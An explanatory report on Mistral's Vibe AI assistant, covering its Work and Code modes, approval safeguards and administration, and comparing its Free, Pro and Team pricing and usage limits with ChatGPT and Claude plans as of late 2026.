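# Mistral's Vibe: plans, prices and enterprise positioning against ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot

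## From Le Chat to Vibe, and how AI assistants are sold to companies

Vibe is the French company Mistral AI's AI assistant. People can use it in a browser, phone app, code editor or terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), and companies buy it for their staff. Until 28 May 2026, it was a chatbot called Le Chat.

Mistral is a Paris-based company founded in 2023. It develops its own language models and offers open-weight versions, which customers can download and run on their own machines. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double the previous one (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Mistral says it operates in 20 countries and has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, the bank HSBC and the chip-equipment maker ASML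 (*Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). In January 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said he expected revenue to pass €1 billion by the end of the year, which VentureBeat judged would still leave Mistral far behind its American competitors.

Three of those competitors' products matter most to a company considering Vibe. ChatGPT is OpenAI's general assistant, with Codex as its programming agent. Claude is Anthropic's assistant, with Claude Code as its programming agent. Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, which many offices already pay for.

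### What changed on 28 May 2026

Mistral announced the new name at its AI Now Summit and in a post, *Vibe gets to work* (2026), where it promised "one agent and one licence across work and code". An agent here carries out multi-step tasks across a company's applications, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Vibe has a Work Mode for office tasks and a Code Mode for programming. Existing users kept their login, conversations and plan. The four plans are Free, Pro ($14.99 a month on launch day), Team ($24.99 per user per month) and Enterprise (negotiated price). The old conversational mode remained as a third tab, Chat, until Mistral began merging it into Work on 22 September.

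Mistral first used the name Vibe for a coding agent that ran in the terminal, and released the first version as a free test in December 2025. Vibe 2.0 ended the free period in January 2026 and came with the paid Le Chat plans, Pro and Team. Timothée Lacroix, a co-founder of Mistral, told VentureBeat at the time that he was most excited about "the use of these tools outside of coding", because an agent that handles files and other software well can do more than write programs. Four months later, Mistral renamed the whole assistant Vibe.

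Most of the product existed before the renaming. InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) describes a release a few weeks earlier that included Work Mode, coding agents that run in the cloud, and a new model, Mistral Medium 3.5, to power them. (heise online's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities* dates Work Mode to April, while The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands LeChat as Vibe* dates it to early May.) On 28 May, Mistral added a separate web page for Code Mode, an extension for the code editor VS Code and some new terminal commands. When heise online tried the product for *Mistral Vibe* (2026) on 29 May, Chat and Work were open to free users, but the web version of Code was not yet public.

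The Decoder called the launch "more merger than relaunch", and that seems right for the licence too, since Le Chat Pro and Team subscribers had been getting the coding tool since January at the same dollar prices. The single licence also did not cover every customer, as some companies still hold seats for Mistral Code, an older coding assistant that Mistral now classes as a legacy Enterprise product.

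### A task in Work Mode

In one of the sample prompts in Mistral's *Choose Work or Code*, the user asks Vibe in ordinary language to find the latest customer feedback in the shared-notes app Notion, group it by theme and prepare a slide deck. If the request is ambiguous, Vibe may first ask a question with ready-made answers, such as which of two projects to look at.

To read the notes, the agent needs a connector, which lets it read from and act in another application. Mistral had more than 60 connectors by June 2026, including ones for Outlook, Slack, Salesforce and GitHub, according to its *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026). Customers can also add their own. The user logs in to Notion once through the connector. Administrators at the user's company can restrict the connector down to single functions, for example by allowing the agent to read files but not delete them.

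On longer jobs, a list of steps appears beside the conversation, and the agent ticks them off as it goes. Each tool use also appears in the conversation, and the user can open it to check its input and output. The draft then appears as a file or in Canvas, Vibe's built-in editor. In *Get started with Work*, Mistral tells users to treat the result as a draft and to check its facts, dates and names against the source.

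So far, the agent has changed nothing outside Vibe. If the user now asks it to email the deck to the sales team, it stops and offers three choices: "Continue" approves this one email, "Always allow" approves the function for the rest of the session, and "Decline" cancels the email. The agent also pauses before posting a message, creating a calendar event or deleting an issue. Users can turn off the pause for individual functions, but Mistral recommends this mainly for functions that only retrieve information. There is a stop button, but Mistral doesn't guarantee that it will work in time, and it can't recall an email that has already reached the mail server.

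Mistral has given conflicting accounts of how a task starts. According to the launch post, Work Mode draws up a plan and gets the user's "sign-off before it starts", and both heise online and The Decoder repeated this. Mistral's June 2026 documentation, *Safety and approvals*, contradicts it: "There is no upfront plan to approve". The agent starts at once, and the user watches the steps appear. The documentation is more detailed and probably the better guide to how the product behaves. A company should therefore expect a check before the agent changes something in another system, but not before it starts reading documents and using up the allowance.

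Users can also schedule a prompt to run every day, week or month, and save a working method as a "skill", a set of instructions that the agent loads when a task needs it. At launch, heise online found that the skill for internal company communications could not fetch material through the connectors, so users had to supply it themselves.

### A task in Code Mode

Another of Mistral's sample prompts is "Run the test suite, fix what fails, and open a PR." A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main version. The developer opens a session from a project, which is a selection of code repositories on the hosting service GitHub.

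Mistral's *Sessions* describes a coding session from start to finish. Mistral creates a sandbox, an isolated temporary computer in the cloud used only for that session, and the agent copies the repositories into it. The agent then repeatedly reads the relevant files, plans an action, edits code or runs a command, and reports the outcome, asking the developer if something is unclear. When it finishes, it saves its changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request with a summary. GitHub records the work under the developer's name, and the company's usual rules on reviews and tests still apply. If a reviewer objects, the developer can paste the comment into the session and the agent tries again. When the session ends, Mistral deletes the sandbox, and the only code that remains is what the agent has sent to GitHub.

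The demonstration on Mistral's product page in December 2026 shows a pull request that fixes a security hole by adding 104 lines and removing 12 across three files.

The sessions can run while the developer's computer is off, and several can run in parallel, up to a limit that depends on the plan. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, a session ends after 24 hours, or sooner if it spends three hours waiting for a reply. Paying users can start 100 sessions a day, and free users who have access can start two.

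Developers could supervise the agent less closely here than in Work Mode. According to the launch post, they could manage sensitive actions and inspect changes as the agent wrote them. But *Limits and lifecycle* lists approvals, cancellation and interruption of cloud sessions as features planned for after the launch, along with a full view of the changes inside Vibe. The pull request was therefore early users' main way to check the agent's work. Developers who wanted to approve each edit could use the terminal version or the VS Code extension, both of which, heise online found, ask permission before changing a file. Developers on a paid plan can also start a session in the terminal and move it to the cloud with the "/teleport" command.

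### What a company has to administer

An individual can subscribe to Pro with just a credit card, but a company with 200 users also has to decide who gets access, how they log in and what happens when they leave. Every vendor's price list uses the same few terms for these arrangements.

A seat is the right of one named person to use a paid plan, billed per month or per year. A company buys a fixed number of seats, which Mistral can assign automatically as people join until none remain. "Provisioning does not buy extra seats", according to its *User management*, so a company with 50 seats has to buy another for its fifty-first user.

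Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees log in to Vibe through their company's identity system, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, usually via a standard called SAML. They don't need a separate password for Vibe, and the company can apply its own login rules. Mistral requires an Enterprise plan for SSO, according to *Configure SSO and domain verification*.

SCIM is a standard that lets a company's identity system create and remove user accounts automatically, while SSO handles the login. Without SCIM, someone has to remember to delete a former employee's account and free the seat.

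An audit log is a record of who did what in the system, kept for security and compliance staff. Mistral's *Admin Console (Settings)* describes the company's audit log as a way to review all activity within the organisation. Mistral also uses the phrase "your audit log" for a different record, the list of commands in a Code Mode session. That list covers one session, and only the person who started the session can see it in Vibe.

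### Three ways of charging

A vendor's cost rises with the amount of text its models process and generate. The industry measures this text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. A chatbot may use a few hundred tokens to answer a short question, while an agent that works through a code repository for an afternoon can use millions. One heavy user may therefore cost a vendor more than a department of light ones. Vendors have three ways of deciding who pays for this usage.

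A flat seat gives the customer a certain amount of use for a fixed fee. A user who reaches the limit has to slow down or stop until the next period. A seat plus metered usage has the same kind of fee, but the vendor bills any use beyond the included amount by quantity, normally per token. In a negotiated contract, the two sides agree in advance on price, volume and special terms, often for a year or more.

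In an invented example, a firm has ten employees. A seat costs €20 a month and includes 10 million tokens, and each further million costs €3. Nine employees use 2 million tokens a month each. The tenth, a developer who runs coding agents all day, needs 60 million. Under the negotiated contract, the firm pays €3,600 a year for ten seats and a shared pool of one billion tokens.

| Way of charging | Monthly bill | What happens to the developer | Who bears the cost of heavy use |
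|---|---|---|---|
| Flat seat | €200 | Reaches the limit after five days | The firm, in lost work |
| Seat plus metered usage | €350 | Works all month | The firm, in money |
| Negotiated contract | €300 | Works all month | The firm, which paid for the volume in advance |

The flat seat has the lowest bill but gets the least work done. If the vendor had set a much higher limit to attract customers, it would have to cover the cost of the developer's usage itself, which gives vendors a good reason to keep limits vague or change them. The nine light users leave 72 million tokens unused, more than enough for the developer, but in this example colleagues can't share their allowances. If the developer's needs double, the metered bill rises to €530 a month. The contract's pool runs out in the eighth month, and what the firm pays after that depends on the terms it negotiated.

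Mistral combines the first two methods. A paid plan has a monthly budget for Vibe Code, and when a user reaches it, the plan can stop working until the next billing period. To continue before then, the company has to turn on Mistral's pay-as-you-go option and buy credits in advance. Mistral emails the administrators when 80% of the last purchase has been used, and requests fail once the credits run out. This protects the company from an unexpectedly large invoice, though less so if it has set its credits to refill automatically.

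The price of metered work can also change while the plan stays the same. According to VentureBeat, the coding tool ran on Devstral 2 in January, at $0.40 per million tokens read and $2.00 per million written. Mistral Medium 3.5 replaced it in the spring, and in a complaint quoted by InfoQ, a user gave the new model's prices as $1.50 and $7.50. A better model may finish a task in fewer tokens, but it would have to use about a quarter as many for the bill to stay the same.

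## The Free and Pro plans beside ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions

Vibe Pro costs $14.99 a month before tax, about a quarter less than OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus and Anthropic's Claude Pro, which each cost $20. The plans' usage limits are much harder to compare, because none of the three companies publishes them in full.

### What Free and Pro include

At launch, Mistral recommended Free for "quick answers and simple everyday tasks" and Pro for complex tasks, deeper reasoning and "all-day coding". The table below follows Mistral's *Pricing* as of 23 October 2026.

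| | Free | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price before tax | $0 | $14.99, or $5.99 for students |
| Messages | Limited | Up to 6 times Free |
| Web searches | Limited | Up to 5 times Free |
| Image generation | Basic | Up to 40 times Free |
| Storage for documents | Limited | Up to 15 GB |
| Scheduled tasks | Up to 5 | Unlimited |
| Coding | Limited sessions | "All-day coding" in the terminal, code editor or browser |
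| API credits | None listed | Apparently $25.50 a month |
| Support | Help centre | Chat and email |

Most of this was the same in May. The Decoder reported the multiples for messages and images and the 15 GB of storage at launch, and heise online reported the multiple for searches. The student discount has grown from 50% in May (a price of about $7.50) to 60% in October.

Sources disagree about what free users can do. TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review* treats Work Mode as a Pro feature, but heise online opened it with a free account the day after the launch. Both found that free users had no cloud coding sessions and could not create Canvas documents, so they could not get the agent's drafts in Vibe's own editor. By October Mistral was offering free users "limited coding sessions", and an FAQ answer on the same page mentions only coding in the terminal. Some free users may also have the two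 cloud sessions a day that Mistral's documentation allows.

API credits pay for requests that a customer's own software sends to Mistral's models. The October price list has two unlabelled figures, $25.50 and $15 a month. The first appears to be for Pro and the second for the student version. If so, a Pro subscriber gets more in credits than the subscription costs.

The credits may not be an extra, though. Mistral's *Subscription* describes one monthly allowance per plan, shared by the customer's API requests and Vibe Code. Mistral doesn't say whether the $25.50 is that allowance. If it is, the amount of "all-day coding" can be estimated. At Medium 3.5's reported prices of $1.50 and $7.50 per million tokens, $25.50 buys 17 million input tokens or 3.4 million output tokens. An agent that read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million would cost $22.50. Mistral also discounts repeated input by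 up to 90%, and coding agents constantly reread the same files, so the allowance might last for a few heavy days or for several weeks.

### Six times an unknown number

The Decoder's main complaint about the launch was that Mistral stated most limits as multiples of the free plan's limits without disclosing what those were. Someone comparing Vibe with ChatGPT can't tell much from "up to 6x" unless they have already used Vibe Free for a month or so. "Up to" also makes six times the maximum, so subscribers may get less.

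TechRadar puts the free plan's limit at around 25 messages a day. Six times that is 150 a day, or about 4,500 in a 30-day month, which would be plenty for most people who type their own questions. But the estimate doesn't seem to come from testing the free plan. The reviewer used Pro and says he turned to third-party sources for plan limits where Mistral's documentation was unclear.

Mistral publishes one absolute daily figure for Pro, 150 "Flash answers", a high-speed response feature that dates from February 2025. Dividing 150 by six gives 25, which matches TechRadar's estimate of the free message limit. The match could support the estimate, but it is equally possible that the estimate was calculated from the Flash answers quota. A limit on one feature also isn't necessarily the limit on all messages.

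A simple daily count is also doubtful because the limits may reset during the day. Mistral's *What is the difference between le Chat Free, Pro, Team, and Enterprise?*, in a copy saved two days before the launch, lists the same multiples of six, five and 40. It adds that the free limits reset every three hours, that daily maximums may also apply, and that all the figures are "indicative". The multiple of 40, which the current price list gives for images, applied to a whole day. Within any three hours, subscribers could get at most 15 times the free amount, so a designer would have needed at least three of these periods to get the full day's images. If Vibe still works this way, 25 messages a day could be too low for someone who uses it from morning to night and too high for someone who needs it for one hour.

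Pro allows up to 40 times as many images as Free, but there is no estimate of Free's image or search limits from which to calculate Pro's. Mistral also doesn't say whether a Work Mode request, which can set off dozens of steps, counts as one message or many. This may be the most important omission, because Mistral sells Vibe as an agent.

### Two confusions about the price

In its launch report, heise online priced Pro at €17.99 and Team at €29.99, but its hands-on test gave €14.99 and €24.99. The Decoder also gave the lower prices, plus tax. Adding France's standard 20% value-added tax (VAT) to the lower prices produces the higher ones (€14.99 × 1.2 is €17.99, and €24.99 × 1.2 is €29.99). Germany's 19% rate would have made Pro €17.84, so heise online, a German outlet, had probably seen the French prices. A private customer in France should expect to pay €17.99 a month for Pro. For a company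 that can reclaim VAT, the prices without tax are the ones to compare.

The second confusion is over the prices, which were not new in May, although The Decoder wrote then that "the pricing is new". Mistral introduced paid plans for Le Chat on 6 February 2025, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Mistral adds major updates to its AI assistant* (2025). The Decoder's *Mistral AI's Le Chat update brings up to 1,000 words per second* gave the prices as $14.99 for Pro and $24.99 per user for Team. The Decoder and VentureBeat reported the same prices in January 2026. eWeek put Team at $29.99 in early 2025, but the other reports contradict this. The dollar price of Pro therefore did not change between February 2025 and October 2026.

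The Pro plan's contents changed while its price stayed the same. In 2025 subscribers got "unlimited" messages and web searches, subject to fair use, according to Neowin's *Mistral AI launches Android and iOS app, introduces free and paid tiers*. The help article with the multiples was already more than four months old when someone saved a copy in May 2026, so "up to 6x" had probably replaced "unlimited" by January, when Pro gained the coding tool. This was before Le Chat became Vibe.

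### What ChatGPT and Claude offer individuals

People who only want to ask questions may not need to pay. ChatGPT's free plan had no limit on text messages in August 2026, Bonifacic (2026) reported for Engadget in *ChatGPT*. That was still true on 20 November, when Medina (2026), in *ChatGPT gratis*, found separate limits on files, images, voice and in-depth research. If TechRadar's estimate is right, free ChatGPT allows more text messages than Vibe Pro. Vibe Free allows up to five scheduled tasks, while free ChatGPT allows three, each running at most once a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 25 August. Claude's free plan can search the web, create files and connect to other applications, but it doesn't include scheduling or Claude Code.

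OpenAI also has a plan that costs less than Vibe Pro, ChatGPT Go. In early 2026 it set Go's US price at $8 a month and promised ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as on the free plan. TechRadar calls Vibe Pro the cheapest premium subscription from a major provider, which is true only if Go doesn't count as premium. There is a fair case for excluding Go, because in June OpenAI's *Pricing* reserved advanced reasoning and expanded use of Codex for Plus and above, and warned that Go might carry advertisements.

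ChatGPT Plus, at $20, is the closer match for Vibe Pro, and it became a stronger one on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened its Dots agents to Plus subscribers. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It also looks for things to do without being prompted. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Vibe's nearest equivalent is the scheduled prompt, which repeats an instruction the user has already written.

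Until that day, Dots required a Pro subscription at $100 a month or more, and OpenAI did not offer them in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they now come with Plus at no extra cost. Europeans can therefore get an agent of this kind for $5.01 a month more than the price of Vibe Pro. OpenAI attributes the change to efficiency. It now sends many of the agents' tasks to cheaper models, and says one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

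Claude Pro costs $20 a month, or $200 for a year paid in advance, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* on 30 November 2026. It includes Claude Code, scheduled tasks, and versions of Claude for Chrome and Microsoft 365. It does not include Anthropic's strongest public models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says Pro subscribers pay for Fable through usage credits from the first message, apart from some temporary launch offers. Mistral gives even free users limited access to its latest models, though that access is worth less if those models are weaker. In January, VentureBeat reported that human evaluators in Mistral's own tests "significantly preferred" Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Devstral 2, though both companies have since released newer models.

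Anthropic doesn't give absolute limits either. In its price list, it promises Pro users "more usage than Free", which is vaguer than Mistral's "up to 6x". The Decoder's objection is good, but it applies to much of the industry.

### Plans at $100 and above

Mistral sells individuals no plan between Pro and pay-as-you-go credits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have several higher-priced plans for people who run agents for much of the day.

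Claude Max costs $100 a month and gives five times the usage of Claude Pro. Claude Ultra costs $200 and gives ten times Pro's weekly usage, without the five-hour limit on the cheaper plans, provided Anthropic has verified the account. Usage rises in proportion to the monthly price, so the advantage of upgrading is the added benefits. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half their weekly limit on Fable, and they get API credits equal to their monthly fee. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* rules out standing discounts on individual plans, including for students.

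The 29 October 2026 copy of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three versions of ChatGPT Pro, at $100, $200 and $500 a month. The $500 plan adds Ultrafast, a mode that uses up the included allowance at eight times the standard rate. Comparing subscriptions by price alone can mislead. From 30 October, OpenAI halved the office and coding work included in the $200 plan without changing the price, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'A new renaissance of creativity'*. OpenAI says the lower allowance reflects more efficient models. That may well be true, since a more efficient model can do the same job with less of the allowance, but subscribers have no published figures to check this against.

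### What the saving is worth

Vibe Pro costs $179.88 before tax over twelve months. The other prices below are US prices, each with the date it was seen.

| Plan | Monthly price | Twelve months | Difference from Vibe Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go (early 2026) | $8 | $96 | $83.88 less |
| ChatGPT Plus (2 December 2026) | $20 | $240 | $60.12 more |
| Claude Pro, paid monthly (30 November 2026) | $20 | $240 | $60.12 more |
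| Claude Pro, paid yearly (30 November 2026) | About $17 | $200 | $20.12 more |
| Claude Max (30 November 2026) | $100 | $1,200 | $1,020.12 more |
| Claude Ultra (30 November 2026) | $200 | $2,400 | $2,220.12 more |
| ChatGPT Pro (29 October 2026) | $100, $200 or $500 | $1,200, $2,400 or $6,000 | $1,020.12 to $5,820.12 more |

A light user who would stay within the limits of either product saves $60.12 a year with Vibe Pro compared with a $20-a-month plan, but only a third of that compared with Claude Pro if they are willing to pay for a year at once. Students pay $5.99 a month for Vibe Pro, or $71.88 a year, which is $168.12 less than a $20-a-month plan. The differences of $1,000 or more are a poor guide to value, because the expensive plans are for people who would probably reach Vibe Pro's limits.

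Vibe Pro costs 75% as much as a $20 subscription, so it is cheaper per task only if the subscriber gets more than 75% as much useful work out of it. Against Claude Pro paid yearly, the threshold is 90%. Nobody outside the companies can work out the real ratio from the price lists, because Mistral counts messages for chat and sets a monthly allowance for coding, while Anthropic limits usage over five hours and over a week. Anthropic warns that the model, conversation length and file size affect how quickly a user reaches the limit. One person might therefore use up Vibe's coding allowance in the first week of the month, while another keeps hitting Claude's five-hour limit without coming close to the weekly one.

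A developer who exceeds the Pro allowance can quickly lose the saving. At the Medium 3.5 prices above, the $5.01 monthly difference buys about 3.3 million input tokens, so a subscriber who buys credits for that much extra use each month pays as much as for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro.

The most reliable way to compare two products is to give them the same real work for a month. One month each of Vibe Pro and a $20 rival costs $34.99 before tax. Vibe Free is a poor substitute for a paid month, since TechRadar found it too restricted to judge the product fairly.

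## The Team plan beside ChatGPT Business and Claude Team

Vibe Pro is about a quarter cheaper than the individual plans from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Vibe Team is only one cent cheaper per user per month than their plans for small and medium-sized companies, ChatGPT Business and Claude Team. Vibe Team costs $24.99 per user per month, and a standard seat in either rival plan costs $25. With annual billing, the monthly prices are $19.99 and $20, respectively.

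These prices exclude tax. The monthly price comes from Mistral's price list of 23 October 2026, and Tools.us.org's *Mistral Vibe Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* gave the same price on 10 November. The Decoder reported a price of €19.99 a month with annual billing at launch, and TechRadar reported $19.99 in July. Mistral confirms a 20% discount for annual billing, which lowers the Team price from $24.99 to $19.99 a month and the Pro price to $11.99.

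Mistral doesn't publish a minimum or maximum number of seats for Team. Its price list shows an unexplained "$50" a month beside the word "Users". Two seats cost $49.98, so this may be the rounded total on a seat counter that starts at two. It's unclear whether a company can reduce the number to one.

### What Team adds to Pro

Storage rises from 15 GB to 30 GB per user. The customer can verify that it owns the web domain its staff use for email, and it can export its data. The Decoder also lists administrative tools for shared workspaces. Mistral promises "even faster responses" but gives no speeds.

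Connectors used to be another reason to upgrade from Pro to Team. In Mistral's comparison of the old Le Chat plans, Team could connect to Google Drive and Microsoft SharePoint, while Pro had only Gmail and Google Calendar. By October Mistral was advertising more than 100 connectors even to free users, so most of that advantage is probably gone. Team still lacks single sign-on, which ChatGPT Business and Claude Team both include in their standard seats.

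It is harder to tell whether Team subscribers can use Vibe more than Pro subscribers. At launch, The Decoder found that the two plans had identical usage limits, and the old Le Chat table also gave both the same multiples. In October, Mistral advertised "even higher limits" for Team on its price list, but the detailed table there gives both plans the same multiples for messages, web searches and images. The FAQ gives one example of a higher limit, 200 Flash answers a day on Team against 150 on Pro.

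The Decoder's finding therefore still holds for nearly every limit Mistral publishes. Team could have a larger coding allowance, but Mistral gives no figure for it, so that possibility is a poor reason for a company to pay extra.

TechRadar thought the jump from Pro to Team was hard to justify for teams of fewer than ten. On annual billing, Team costs $8 more per user per month, or $480 more a year for a team of five. That may be worth it if people join and leave often or share a lot of documents, but five people who mostly work alone would get little for the extra money.

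Moving from an individual plan to a team plan raises the price more with Vibe than with Claude or ChatGPT. On monthly billing, a Vibe Team seat costs 67% more than Vibe Pro, while standard seats in Claude Team and ChatGPT Business cost 25% more than Claude Pro and ChatGPT Plus. This is why Mistral can be clearly cheaper for individuals but not for teams.

### How the prices converged

Mistral's Team plan was cheaper than ChatGPT's and Claude's when it launched at $24.99 a month per seat in February 2025, and Mistral has kept that price. Anthropic's help pages from June 2025 list Claude Team at $30 a month, or $25 on annual billing. The comparison site SubChoice gives the same prices for ChatGPT Business, which was called ChatGPT Team until August 2025. SubChoice is a weak source for the $30, but OpenAI later confirmed the $25. At those prices, a company with 20 seats on monthly billing saved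 $1,202.40 a year by choosing Mistral.

Anthropic changed its prices first. On 28 January 2026, it cut the standard Claude Team seat to $25 a month, or $20 on annual billing (*Updates to Claude Team*, 2026). The same update set the price of a Premium seat, which has five times the usage, at $125 a month, or $100 on annual billing.

OpenAI followed on 2 April, lowering the annual price of ChatGPT Business from $25 to $20 (*Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026). OpenAI didn't mention the monthly price in that announcement, but by August this was $25 too. Its Premium seats went on sale on 25 August, also at $125 or $100 (*Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business*, 2026).

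Neither company mentioned Mistral in these announcements. OpenAI ended up with the same prices as Anthropic for both types of seat, so the two were probably competing with each other. Mistral kept its own price the same but lost most of its price advantage.

### What a seat includes

The table combines Mistral's price list with OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* and Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*. Prices are per user per month, before tax.

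| | Vibe Team (23 October 2026) | ChatGPT Business (4 December 2026) | Claude Team (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard seat, monthly billing | $24.99 | $25 | $25 |
| Standard seat, annual billing | $19.99 (July 2026) | $20 | $20 |
| Premium seat | None | $125, or $100 on annual billing | $125, or $100 on annual billing |
| Minimum seats | None published | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum seats | None published | 200 | 150 |
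| Included usage | Mostly the same multiples of Free as Pro; coding allowance not published | Limits not given as amounts; Premium has five times Standard | 1.25 times Claude Pro per session, or 6.25 times with Premium; weekly limits also apply |
| API credits | No figure for Team | None | $20 per standard seat and $100 per premium seat, pooled, up to $500 a month |
| When the allowance runs out | Work can stop, or the company pays per token | The user waits, or the company buys shared credits | The user waits, or the company buys credits at API prices |

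The seat limits change often. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* required at least two seats, but by December it required only one. The maximum of 200 seats has applied since 24 August 2026, and workspaces created before then keep their earlier limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both direct customers who need more seats to their Enterprise plans. If Mistral really has no maximum, a company with 300 users could stay on Mistral's published Team price, which neither rival would allow a new customer to do.

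Anthropic is the clearest of the three companies about how its seats compare. On monthly billing, Claude Pro costs $20, a standard Team seat costs $25 for 1.25 times Pro's allowance per session, and a Premium seat costs $125 for 6.25 times. A company therefore pays the same $20 per Pro-sized session allowance as an individual Pro subscriber. Anthropic doesn't state the weekly Team limits as multiples of Pro's, so the ratio may differ for someone who works with Claude all week.

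A standard ChatGPT Business seat may include less Codex use than ChatGPT Plus. In August, a customer wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Business Premium Seats*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that the Business quota appeared to be only 40–50% of the Plus quota. This is one customer's estimate, and OpenAI has since changed the allowances on some other plans. Still, a company moving developers from Plus to Business should first check how much coding they can do on one seat.

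### API credits

Claude Team has an advantage for companies that also build their own software. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* dates the monthly API credits to 7 October 2026. The credits cover requests that a company's programs send to Claude and some automated agents, but they don't increase the usage allowance on any seat.

In *How is my Team plan bill calculated?*, Anthropic's example team has three standard and two premium seats and receives $260 a month in API credits. Adding a premium seat would raise this to $360, so each premium seat brings $100 in credits and each standard seat $20. Twenty standard seats would therefore bring $400 a month, the same as their price on annual billing. The credits don't benefit a company that doesn't use Claude's API, but one that already spends $400 a month on it would in effect get the seats free.

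ChatGPT Business includes no API usage. Mistral appears to give Pro users $25.50 of usage a month, but its price list shows no such amount for Team. If each Team seat got the same amount, 20 seats would have $510 a month, more than Claude Team's $400. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Mistral counts both API requests and Vibe Code against one allowance. A buyer should ask Mistral for the Team figure in writing.

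### What happens when someone needs more

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a company mix standard and premium seats, so it can buy more usage only for the people who need it. OpenAI's Premium seats also remove the five-hour usage limit. One forum user called this the only benefit, since the seat offers "five times the limit, five times the cost", but it could be important for a developer whose agent would otherwise stop mid-afternoon.

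On an annual contract, a customer can upgrade a user at once by paying the difference for the rest of the year. In Anthropic's example, a company with ten standard seats upgrades five of them on 1 April and pays $3,616.44 for the remaining nine months. But a customer can't reduce its number of premium seats until the annual renewal, according to Anthropic's *Purchase and manage seats on Team plans*. OpenAI has the same rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers reassign existing premium seats to other users.

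A company can avoid the commitment by starting with monthly billing, but OpenAI applies one billing schedule to the whole workspace. With 15 standard and five premium seats, the company would pay $1,000 a month instead of $800, so a three-month trial would cost $600 more than the annual rate. On an annual contract, five unneeded premium seats would cost $400 a month more than standard ones until the contract ends, so the trial is probably better for a company unsure of its needs.

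Companies can also pay for extra usage. Anthropic charges its standard API prices, and Team customers buy credits in advance, according to *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*. The credits expire after 12 months and are not refundable. The owner can set a monthly spending limit for the whole organisation and, in some organisations, for each person. Anthropic also sells discounted bundles, through which a Team customer can buy up to $3,000 worth of usage a month. OpenAI sells credits that the whole workspace shares. In its August promotion, $100 bought 2,500 credits, or four cents each.

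On 2 April, OpenAI began letting Business customers add Codex-only seats, which had no monthly fee or rate limits, and pay only for the tokens used. On 24 June, it withdrew these seats for new customers and for existing ones that had never added one. Workspaces that already had a Codex-only seat can still add more. For a developer who needs only Codex, such a seat is cheaper than a premium one if the tokens cost less than $100 a month.

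Mistral has no premium seat, so a Team user who needs more has to rely on pay-as-you-go.

### A year's bill for 20 people

Suppose a company buys 20 seats on annual billing and everyone stays within the included usage. Vibe Team costs $4,797.60 a year ($19.99 × 20 × 12), while ChatGPT Business and Claude Team each cost $4,800, so choosing Mistral saves $2.40. With monthly billing, each plan costs about $1,200 more a year, and the saving is the same.

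These prices are in US dollars. The Decoder reported Mistral's prices as the same numbers in euros, and OpenAI and Anthropic say their prices vary by country. For a European company, the local price or the exchange rate could easily matter more than the $2.40.

The bill changes if five of the 20 are developers who run coding agents for much of the day. At OpenAI or Anthropic, 15 standard seats and five premium seats cost $9,600 a year. Twenty Vibe Team seats still cost $4,797.60, so the company can spend $4,802.40 a year on metered usage, or $80.04 per developer per month, before Mistral costs more.

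How many tokens this buys depends on the model. *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, lists Mistral Large 4, which came out on 6 October, at $0.68 per million tokens read and $2.09 per million written. Medium 3.5 is much more expensive, at $1.50 and $7.50. If an agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, $80.04 buys about 90 million tokens read and 9 million written with Large 4, but about 36 million and 3.6 million with Medium 3.5.

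The next table assumes that each of the five developers uses 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens a month beyond what a standard seat includes. It also assumes that the three standard seats include the same amount of usage, that a premium seat covers the extra, and that no vendor discounts repeated input. Anthropic's metered usage is priced at the rates for Claude Fable 5.2, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens according to Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model prices on his blog.

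| Option for 15 office workers and 5 developers | Seats per year | Metered usage per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Team with Mistral Large 4 | $4,797.60 | $2,667 | $7,464.60 |
| ChatGPT Business or Claude Team with five premium seats | $9,600 | None | $9,600 |
| Vibe Team with Mistral Medium 3.5 | $4,797.60 | $6,750 | $11,547.60 |
| Claude Team with standard seats and Fable 5.2 | $4,800 | $36,000 | $40,800 |

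Mistral costs $2,135.40 less than the premium seats if developers use Large 4, but $1,947.60 more if they use Medium 3.5. Mistral's product page showed Vibe running Large 4 in December, but its October price list recommended Medium for most tasks and coding. A company that chooses Vibe to save money should check which model its developers are using.

Mistral discounts repeated input by up to 90%. If four-fifths of the input qualified for the full discount, the total with Medium 3.5 would fall to $8,307.60, which is less than the premium seats cost.

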